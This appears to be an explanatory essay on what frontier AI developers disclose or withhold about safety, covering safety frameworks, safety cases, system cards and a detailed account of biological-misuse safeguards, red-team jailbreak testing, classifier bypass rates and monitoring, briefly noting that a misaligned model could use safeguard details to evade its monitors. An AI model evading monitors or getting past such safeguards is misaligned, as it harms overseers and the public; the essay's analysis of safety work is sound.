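# What AI developers publish about safety and what they keep confidential

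## The documents, their readers and the reasons for confidentiality

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. They write a great deal about the models' safety, including whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it might work against the people in charge of it, and what the company has done to prevent this. The companies publish some of this writing online the day a model comes out, share some in confidence with regulators or outside reviewers, and keep some internal. The public and confidential documents often describe the same model and the same tests, so what an outsider can judge depends on how much of the confidential material the developer includes in the public documents.

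### From the safety framework to the regulator's report

The first document, the safety framework, usually exists before the model does. It is a developer's standing policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all its frontier models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training,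 which a thief could copy and run), and eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

During and after training, staff test the model and write up their findings. This internal assessment contains the full methods and results, along with the staff's doubts about them, and outsiders mostly learn about it second-hand. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged on its website that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a task many times and keeping the best attempt. It said that its internal Capability Report disclosed these limitations and that it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model's ability was low.

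A developer may then use the test results and a description of its safeguards to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use or behaviour of a model, such as access limits, monitoring, and classifiers (models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers). On release, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, behaviour and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the two types of card overlap in practice.

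A risk report is a developer's assessment of the overall risk from its models, issued periodically rather than with each model release. The developer redacts the public version, removing passages that remain in the full document. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company issues a risk report every three to six months. Much of the content overlaps with system cards, but the risk report also judges the overall level of risk and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it.

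Regulators also receive documents. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report on each model's severe risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it has released the model. A model can therefore be doing important work before outsiders have any document about it. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development.

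| Document | Contents | Author | Readers | Usual status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Risks, capability thresholds, planned safeguards, conditions for halting | Developer | Anyone | Public |
| Internal assessment | Full test methods and results, known flaws, staff judgements | Developer's own staff | Management, sometimes the board | Confidential |
| Safety case | Scope, objectives, arguments and evidence for one system | Developer, sometimes with outside help | Internal reviewers and executives; in some schemes a regulator or outside reviewer | Confidential, or public with redactions |
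| System card | Test results, behaviour and safeguards of a newly released model | Developer | Anyone | Public |
| Risk report | Threats, capabilities, safeguards and overall risk across several models | Developer | Anyone, for the public version; staff, the board and external reviewers, for fuller ones | Public with redactions |
| Report to a regulator | Risk assessments of a model, or summaries of risk from internal use | Developer | The regulator | Confidential, sometimes with a public summary |

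### What a safety case contains

Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by showing that their systems followed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) how the method could apply to AI. A developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to proceed. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

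The case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary model. The *scope* defines the system and its setting. In their example, the model has a trillion parameters and is open to anyone with a free online account, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The scope also defines when the case expires. The example allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training. Once the model reaches those limits, the developer must write a new case.

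The *objectives* define "safe enough". In the sketch, the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million per year.

The next part is the *arguments*, a set of claims that together imply the objective. The sketch uses what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument: the system is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious damage, even if it tried. In its simplest form, the argument claims that any system below certain capability "red lines" poses less than the stated risk, and that this system is below them even after allowing for later improvement.

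*Evidence* supports the claims. For the sketch, it would include an evaluation report with the test script attached, the names and conclusions of the experts who helped set the red lines, a report from external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release.

Developers can test whether a system is below a red line, but no practical set of evaluations could measure a rate of one in ten million per year. The number therefore depends heavily on the claim that the red lines are in the right place, and the evidence for that claim is largely expert judgement. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration, do not claim it is sound even for near-term systems, and expect early safety cases to use broader, qualitative objectives.

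The kind of safety argument a developer makes also affects how much it can publish. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably make inability arguments already, and saying publicly that a model cannot do something is fairly harmless. They expect that argument to fail as models improve. A developer would then have to show that its safeguards contain a dangerous model (a control argument), that the model reliably behaves well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). A control argument has to describe the safeguards in enough detail to convince a sceptic, and the same detail would interest anyone trying to defeat them. The pressure to keep safety arguments confidential will therefore probably grow as those arguments become more important.

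Safety frameworks and safety cases both deal with thresholds and safeguards, but a framework is a company's policy for every frontier model it builds, while a safety case is an argument about one model. A company could follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model if it had set the wrong thresholds. Buhl and colleagues therefore say a safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that satisfies it poses no unacceptable risk.

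A safety case can serve three roles in relation to a developer's safety framework. It can document that the developer followed the framework for a specific system. It can also make the framework more flexible, because the developer can promise sufficient safeguards instead of naming exact measures years ahead, then use the case to argue that the safeguards it chose are sufficient. Finally, it can make explicit what the framework only assumes, such as that a model below the thresholds is harmless. The flexibility has a drawback for the public, because people who cannot read the case have little way to judge whether safeguards are "sufficient", whereas they could check a promise to take a named measure if they had some access to the facts.

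Buhl and colleagues see this difficulty in regulation too. Rules are public and usually short enough to read, but safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, so third parties can struggle to tell whether a regulator is reviewing them properly. They suggest that regulators publish their review guidance, explain individual decisions or submit to audits. They also report that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, although most practitioners believe it does.

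### Reasons for withholding

The reason for confidentiality most directly related to safety is that published details can help attackers. A full account of a safeguard shows people where to attack it, and Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, might use the same details to evade its monitors. Information hazards are a wider class of true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, with any AI system or none. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) mentions details of specific pathogens alongside weaknesses in safeguards, and warns that outside evaluators could misuse or leak either. A description of a gap in a classifier loses much of its value to an attacker once the developer has closed the gap, but instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous.

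Trade secrets cover training methods, model designs and plans. Charnock and colleagues give the example of how a developer splits its computing power between internal and public models. An outsider could use that figure to judge how fast the company is automating its own research, but a competitor could use it to guess at strategy and might speed up in response, which would harm both safety and business.

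Legal duties can also forbid disclosure, for instance under export controls, national security restrictions or contracts with other firms. Details about individuals can be withheld to protect their privacy. Anthropic's redaction policy lists all of these grounds and groups attackers and information hazards under public safety.

Embarrassment is not on that list, but it is plainly a motive. Charnock and colleagues observe that a developer who admits to running models with little human oversight could attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. A company might therefore prefer to stay silent, but nobody else has a reason to accept this, since examining such oversight is a regulator's job. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats damage to reputation and exposure to lawsuits as obstacles that a reporting system has to get around.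 It proposes letting developers report some incidents to one another anonymously, while governments with good enough information security would see the developers' names. It also suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part, partly because a duty to disclose test results could lead a developer to test less thoroughly.

In practice, companies' motives for confidentiality are often mixed. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) gives the example of training data, which companies often call commercially sensitive. A dataset that no competitor has is an advantage, but critics allege that openness would also reveal scraped copyrighted material and give evidence to people suing the companies. Readers can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph which motive was behind it. This is much of the argument for an external reviewer,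 an outside body that reads the confidential material and publishes a judgement on it.

### The Seoul commitment

On 21 May 2024, around an international summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had made voluntary promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists eight commitments. Most concern how companies assess and limit severe risks. The companies also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

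Under Commitment VII, companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, the more detailed information that they cannot publish.

Companies should publish by default, and a company that doesn't must still give the information to somebody. Embarrassment is not one of the exceptions. A company can't withhold a trade secret without weighing its sensitivity against the benefit to society. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the same weighing applies to information that would increase risk. Belfield stresses proportionality for commercial secrets, and where full publication could increase risk, he would limit the full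 version to trusted actors.

The commitment is weaker on enforcement. It names nobody to check whether companies apply its exceptions honestly, and it requires them to share information with trusted actors only "as appropriate". Some of that looseness carried over into later frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks for sharing information with governments and industry peers, because the framework's key verbs were "may" and "aim to". Its developer aimed to inform governments if the developer itself judged that a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

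### Matching information to readers

Kolt did his work on responsible reporting at Google DeepMind, and the proposal accounts for competition between developers. Governments receive all the reported information, which covers how a company builds and uses its models, the risks and incidents it has found, and its safeguards. Competing developers and independent experts receive the material on risks and safeguards but nothing commercially sensitive about development, and a developer receives this material only if it also contributes. The general public is not a recipient.

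In the worked examples given by Kolt and colleagues, a list of the biology papers and datasets used to train a model goes only to governments, while results of tests on whether the model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen go to governments, competitors and experts. Access therefore depends more on how commercially sensitive the information is than on how dangerous it is. Kolt and colleagues address danger mainly by setting conditions for readers, who must be able to keep the material secure. Governments must also have the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and enough independence to do so impartially. Developers could also limit the most dangerous findings to certain agencies. Kolt and colleagues concede that their categories overlap, since a new technique for making models behave as intended is a safeguard but arguably also a capability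 that a company would want to protect.

Belfield starts from Commitment VII and asks what companies should share before they begin to train a model. On security, he thinks a company could state publicly that its protections are good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government what those protections are. It could also say which groups will test the model and for how long, with little commercial cost, since system cards reveal much of this later. Whether to disclose training dates and computing power is harder to decide, because they could reveal release plans and costs. On these, Belfield mostly says that companies must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

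His most useful point is that readers can check a company's figures against each other. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between the length of a training run, the computing power, the size of the dataset and the expected capability, so if a company reports all four and they do not match, readers know to ask questions. Withholding one figure makes the other three harder to verify, which a developer can easily miss when it considers each disclosure separately.

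Both papers could cite a US executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Other parts of the early proposals have had more success. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. Regulators in California, New York and the EU now receive information that the public does not, roughly as Kolt and colleagues wanted. Yet Charnock and colleagues found in April 2026 that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments, or how much of it should be public. They also propose layered disclosure, with summaries for the public and details for regulators and trusted third parties.

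Work on full safety cases has progressed less. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, judged that nobody could yet write one for models much more advanced than those available at the time, and set out to produce partial sketches instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists a series of such sketches and templates, and notes that none of the work it cites on safety cases for alignment had been through formal peer review. For a time, Anthropic's policy required something close to a safety case, an "affirmative case" about misalignment, once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It published the "external-facing version" of a report on the model's potential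 for sabotage.

Even the frameworks, which anyone can read, change in ways that are hard to track. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions and found that readers could not identify two-thirds of the material changes from the developers' own accounts. The omitted changes tended to loosen the policy, though the study makes no claim about intent. A marked-up comparison of the old and new texts would solve the problem, but neither of the two legal regimes that now rely on frameworks requires one. Anthropic posts such comparisons for several versions of its policy, but lists none for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026.

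## Safeguards against biological misuse: what a full safety case would reveal

Once a model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can no longer rely on an inability argument and has to argue that its safeguards keep that help from people who would misuse it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a control safety case. For biology, such a case contains almost every kind of sensitive material, which makes it a hard test of how much a developer can publish.

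*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety case for an imaginary developer. It leaves the type of harm open, though some of the evidence it lists concerns pathogens. The nearest real document is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), written for the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Opus 4 was the first model to get AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's policy at the time required these for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but could not rule it out. The public version of the report has redactions. According to its opening note, the internal version has more detail on company secrets, matters that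 could help attackers and unfinished analyses.

### The claim

The top claim in the imaginary case is that the AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold, *T*, which could be measured in expected deaths a year or financial damage. To support this claim, the developer has to show that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm, that safeguards keep the risk from that route below *T*, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

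A claim like this teaches nobody anything dangerous, and the public has good reason to see the threshold because it bears the risk. Anthropic's claim has no such threshold. Its policy asked for safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely paths to a weapon and putting significant obstacles in them. It argued that nobody could yet put a confident number on the risk because there are no solid real-world statistics to base one on. That is a fair point, and Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Still, safeguards that put "significant obstacles" in an attacker's way could leave a lot of risk or very little.

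### The threat model

A threat model describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and where an AI model would help them. The rest of the safety case depends on it, because nobody can test safeguards without knowing which questions an attacker would need answered. Clymer and colleagues have experts narrow a broad danger to a specific pathway, then write a set of harmful requests that represents it. If the experts choose the wrong pathway, good results in later tests may prove very little.

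This part of the safety case is also the most dangerous to publish. Experts' list of the most worrying pathways is an information hazard even if every item on it comes from a published paper, because it spares an attacker the work of choosing between them. A list of the steps at which such projects usually fail is also hazardous, because it would help attackers as well as the defenders who need it to put safeguards in the right places. Nobody can withdraw this information once it is out. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so publishing research on how to make a pathogen may do little to help defenders.

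Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a companion report on the same launch, says it leaves out specifics because they might make attempts at misuse more likely. It says only that the processes in question take a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and usually include one or more bottlenecks. Anthropic also names its advisers, including Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, but does not disclose what they told it. In the safeguards report's table of policy requirements, the entry for threat modelling is a single line saying that the details are internal.

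Much depends on Anthropic's published assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Because of it, Anthropic designed its safeguards mainly to prevent sustained help. It admits that someone might instead get a good plan in a short time and carry it out alone, but it provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis. Any reader can see that this is a weak point, but judging how weak requires seeing and understanding the biology that Anthropic withheld. That material would be useful only to specialists in biological weapons, such as those in government agencies with secure facilities, or to an external reviewer who employs some, so most AI evaluators don't need to see it.

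### Capability tests

The next step is to measure how much the model would help if it had no safeguards. Developers usually do this with a "helpful-only" version, which they train to answer every request. In Clymer and colleagues' method, experts use the results to estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, both with the unprotected assistant and without any assistant.

Companies publish a lot about their tests for biological risk, because a score reveals much less than the questions behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, where experts averaged about 0.22. Biology experts who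 worked with the model gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Anthropic also reports that the model made errors of scale, presented guesses as established figures and rarely came up with new ideas. Users without the expertise to challenge it tended to carry its mistakes forward.

Anthropic concludes from this that the model may be able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so it applies the matching safeguards. It also concludes that the model cannot replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Readers can follow the reasoning, compare the scores with those of earlier models and disagree about the cut-off, but they can't look at the virology tasks to judge whether 0.80 is a sensible bar. Anthropic plans to drop another test, on the screening of DNA orders,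 because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the model's designs would work.

Developers can publish some evidence because they tested a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. In an exercise for the same card, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Teams of generalists did almost as well as teams with plant-disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic can describe this exercise in detail because it was about stopping a pathogen, but readers have to trust that skill at defence is some guide to skill at attack.

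Capability results alone seldom settle whether a model has reached a dangerous level, and companies have often acted before they were sure. OpenAI wrote in the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, a 2025 product, that it would apply its safeguards for high biological capability without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The wording of a threshold also matters as much as any score. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Readers can see this change without access to confidential evidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company says that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new wording.

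### Safeguard tests

If the capability tests show that the model could help, the developer needs to know how much effort it takes to get that help from the protected version. The imaginary developer's safeguards are fairly typical. It trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report weaknesses and retrains daily against new attacks. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such protections. A universal jailbreak works on practically any question, so whoever has one effectively has an unprotected model.

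A red team takes the experts' list of harmful requests and tries to get them answered. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives, and records how long the tester took to get it. The results give each tester a curve of requests fulfilled against hours of effort. Bans complicate the measurement, because a tester who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers keep their accounts, tell them when they would have lost one, and add time to their recorded hours. A separate team works out how much time an attacker would lose to a ban.

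The curves are informative only if the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers, so a reviewer would want to know who the testers were, what the developer paid them for success, whether they held shares in the company, and what they knew about the safeguards. The developer could safely disclose all of this except the testers' names. Logs of successful attacks are instructions for repeating them, so until the developer has fixed the weakness, the logs should go only to people who are fixing it or checking the fix.

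Anthropic published many of its test results. In a public challenge, participants tried to get eight questions about chemical weapons past its classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded with the first question, four succeeded with all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. In an earlier trial, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew out as much detail as an unprotected model gives.

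These results are impressive, but they come from different classifiers from the ones Anthropic deployed. The company acknowledges that the deployed versions might be easier to beat because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. They also initially covered only biological weapons, whereas the challenge was about chemical ones. To address these differences, Anthropic ran the new classifiers against a collection of earlier attacks. They blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had held out in the trial. This is useful evidence about known attacks, but much weaker evidence about attacks a determined person would invent.

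Information hazards affect even the choice of test questions. One public set of hazardous-knowledge questions and the virology test with images both omit the most dangerous material, so Anthropic's classifiers did not need to block every item. They blocked 64.6% of the first and 72.3% of the second. They blocked 100% of the items from Anthropic's own trial of planning an attack, but outsiders cannot see those items.

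Publishing detail lets readers catch problems with a developer's claims. Anthropic wrote that answers from the unprotected model consistently scored much higher than answers from jailbreaks, which would mean that a jailbreak makes the model's help worse. Its table shows this for seven of the eight questions, but on the other, the jailbreak answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. The company also acknowledged that participants usually moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, which would lower their scores whatever the jailbreak did to the model. An appendix describes a better test, in which Anthropic gave 24 people with no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an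 extra day to make up for technical problems, and the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group and a single jailbreak, the test supports only a narrow conclusion, and Anthropic warns against applying it to all jailbreaks.

OpenAI also publishes jailbreak results, but only for one layer of its protection. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company attacked the main model without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. The prompts covered biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half came from an automated attacker not used in training, which makes the test more convincing. These results are fairly safe to publish because an attacker would still face the other layers, but they don't show how well the whole system resists attacks.

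### Breaches and the time to repair them

Safeguards that pass every test before release can fail afterwards, when far more people are trying to get around them. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer therefore keeps testing throughout deployment, and buys or collects jailbreaks from wherever a novice might find them. If the forecast risk approaches *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

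Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation. In the simulation, novices begin their projects at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak appears and all the safeguards stop working. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because the novices needed time to make use of the help, so a one-month response would be quick enough. It would be too slow to prevent a harm that someone could bring about in days, and they leave that problem open.

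Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. In one experiment, it had a language model generate variations on known attacks and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took an hour or two, though putting it into production could take days. The share of harmless questions blocked in one set of advanced biology questions also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%.

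A reviewer would want a log of every breach, showing when the company learned of it, fixed it and confirmed the fix. The company can publish these dates and the number of breaches, but it has to limit the details of an unfixed weakness to the people repairing it. Details of the monitoring stay sensitive for longer, because an attacker who knows exactly what triggers an alert can avoid setting it off.

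Clymer and colleagues give only two lines of evidence for the claim that the safeguards will stay in place: the developer's procedures, and the unlikelihood that an outsider would be willing and able to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's most serious known failure on biology was a failure to keep safeguards in place. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no alert reached a reviewer.

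When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model search the transcripts. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But the gap opened in the same month that Anthropic published its safeguards report, which discusses seven ways around the safeguards, none involving contractors on these platforms. Reading the unredacted report would probably not have helped a reviewer find the gap, because the company did not know about it. A reviewer would have had a better chance of finding it with the right to inspect the systems and ask for every way that anyone can reach the model.

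### Residual risk

What remains is the risk after all the safeguards have done their work. Clymer and colleagues calculate it with what they call an uplift model, uplift being the extra help that an attacker gets from AI. The risk in any situation is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The integral averages *p*(*t*), the chance of success after an amount of time *t*, weighted by *f*(*t*), which describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer calculates *R* for a world with the protected assistant and subtracts *R* for a world with no assistant.

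The formula represents safeguards as a delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a novice needs 60 answers and asks two questions a day, which would take 30 days with an unprotected model. If the red team's curves imply that getting around the safeguards for all 60 answers takes another 45 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 75 as they would otherwise have had on day 30. Many people would give up before then, so the average chance of success falls.

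This makes the logic clear but also shows how much depends on judgement. The model assumes that time is the only thing AI changes, that attempts are independent, and that attackers ask the same questions in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. Clymer and colleagues say that some of the assumptions are false and that a developer can make all of them cautious. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and attackers' willingness to persist, so a reviewer needs their reasoning as well as their figures. But evaluations that are too cautious and keep "crying wolf" would burden companies needlessly.

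Little evidence exists about how many people try to use AI models to develop biological weapons. WDBO (2026), an American news outlet, reported on an Anthropic study of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, which found that some unnamed users had asked its models for help with work that might have led to a biological weapon. The cases a company detects are a poor guide to the total, partly because a serious attempt can look much like ordinary research.

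Anthropic's safeguards report gives no overall figure for residual risk, but it makes one forecast that outsiders can check. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It defines publicly known jailbreaks as those anyone can find with an internet search, so independent researchers could track them, though they would miss jailbreaks that people keep private or sell. An attacker's chance of getting help is also not the same as the forecast's 10% or 20% of days. Over a two-month project, an attacker would have several days when a public jailbreak was available, but might get little from each if the project needs steady guidance.

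By September 2026 Anthropic had publicly concluded that its safeguards made the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons low, "but still not negligible". The card's biology section lists the types of safeguard in one sentence, from classifiers to protection against model theft, and refers readers to the company's risk report for the reasons.

### An invented example

A small calculation shows what a reader loses when one figure is missing. All of the numbers here are invented. Say that a developer promises to keep the expected number of successful misuses below 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years, and estimates it like this:

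Expected successful misuses a year = serious attempters × chance of getting help despite the safeguards (*p*) × chance that the help is decisive

The developer publishes its estimates of 20 serious attempters a year and a 0.02 chance that the help turns a failure into a success. It withholds *p* because it comes from the red team's results and attackers would learn from it how good their chances are.

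| Chance of getting help (*p*) | Calculation | Expected misuses a year | Below the limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 20 × 0.5 × 0.02 | 0.2 | No, four times over |

The developer announces that the risk is below the limit. A member of the public can work out that the developer must believe *p* is less than 0.125, since 20 × 0.125 × 0.02 is exactly 0.05. But that only restates the developer's conclusion. If the true value of *p* is 0.5, the public document won't reveal it. A reviewer who sees *p* and the tests behind it can check the multiplication and whether the tests justify the figure.

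A reviewer who sees *p* still has to rely on an estimate of the number of serious attempters. If there are 60 instead of 20, a *p* of 0.05 gives a result of 0.06, which is over the limit. The developer published its estimate of 20, so outside experts can debate it without special access. The developer could also publish a ceiling for *p*, such as 0.1, and have the reviewer confirm that the true value is below it. Anyone could then do the calculation, and an attacker would learn little except that the odds are poor.

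### Does secrecy protect safeguards?

Computer security has a long tradition of doubting that details of safeguards help attackers. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about the system except the key. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, and the slogan that there is no security through obscurity comes from it. A design is harder to replace than a key, and defenders who rely on a secret design may not notice when the enemy has learned it.

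An AI classifier has nothing quite like a key. What it blocks depends on its training, and attackers can learn about the boundary by sending requests, without reading any documents, as the participants in Anthropic's challenge did. Still, the principle suggests asking of any safety case whether its conclusion would hold if attackers read all of it. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice attacker would. If testers worked only from public information, their results hold only while everything else stays secret, and a leak could invalidate them. The developer can safely publish a good deal more if testers had the internal documents and still took weeks to get past the safeguards.

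The slogan isn't always right, either. The legal scholar Peter Swire noted in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), a message to a security mailing list, that soldiers have the opposite saying, "loose lips sink ships". His *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) tries to work out when each saying applies. Secrecy is most useful against a first attack. It loses value when attacks are frequent, when attackers learn from each attempt, and when they share what they learned. Disclosure is most useful when outsiders can help improve the defence and the defender can make the improvements quickly. As Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* observes, the model uses only rankings of high and low, not numbers. Secrecy makes sense for a minefield, since an army has little to learn from outsiders about where it put the mines. It works poorly for widely used software, because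 millions of people can probe it and the flaws come out anyway.

A chatbot's safeguards are closer to the software. Attempts take little effort, people trade jailbreaks online, and the developer can update the system centrally. But attackers may learn less from each attempt than this suggests. A novice can see that the model has answered but often can't tell whether the answer is correct. In Anthropic's challenge, a grader told participants how they were doing, and on one question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Real attackers have no grader, and identity checks and bans add to the effort each attempt takes. A developer that published its grading guides would give attackers some of the feedback they lack.

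Shevlane and Dafoe, who were then at Oxford, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the case for openness from computer security too readily. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the fix usually removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that nobody can fix this way. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in voices they recognise. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant share of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. They also warn that attackers who get hold of a detection system can practise against it.

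Their argument is about publishing research, and it applies more strongly to some parts of a safety case than to others. It is strongest for the biology in the threat model, because no developer can patch the human body's vulnerability to a virus. It is much weaker for a flaw in a classifier that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can change the classifier for every user at once. If a model's weights are public, its developer can't recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. So describing the same weakness could be harmless in one company's report and dangerous in another's.

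### Testers with inside access

A developer can have its safeguards tested without publishing them by showing them to a few skilled people and asking them to try to get past them. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 they described giving government testers unreleased versions of safeguards, models with some protections removed, and internal documents. The testers found universal jailbreaks. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's protection against biological misuse, and one discovery led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

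Access presumably helped, since people find more when they can see which layer stopped them, but these results don't prove it. The government testers are also unusually skilled, and they worked on different systems from the participants in the public challenge. The results also count against relying on secrecy, because the weaknesses were already there and somebody without the documents might have found them more slowly. The companies published a general account of the testers' findings and their own response, but not the number of serious weaknesses still open at release, which would matter most to a safety case.

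Bug bounties are a cheaper form of the same thing. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and estimated that the top reward would pay a skilled tester about $520 an hour. Invited participants work with test questions related to the company's threat model, so people outside the company and the government already see a small part of the confidential material. But these participants have less information than the institutes, and learn only whether they got past the safeguards.

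### Publication after a fix

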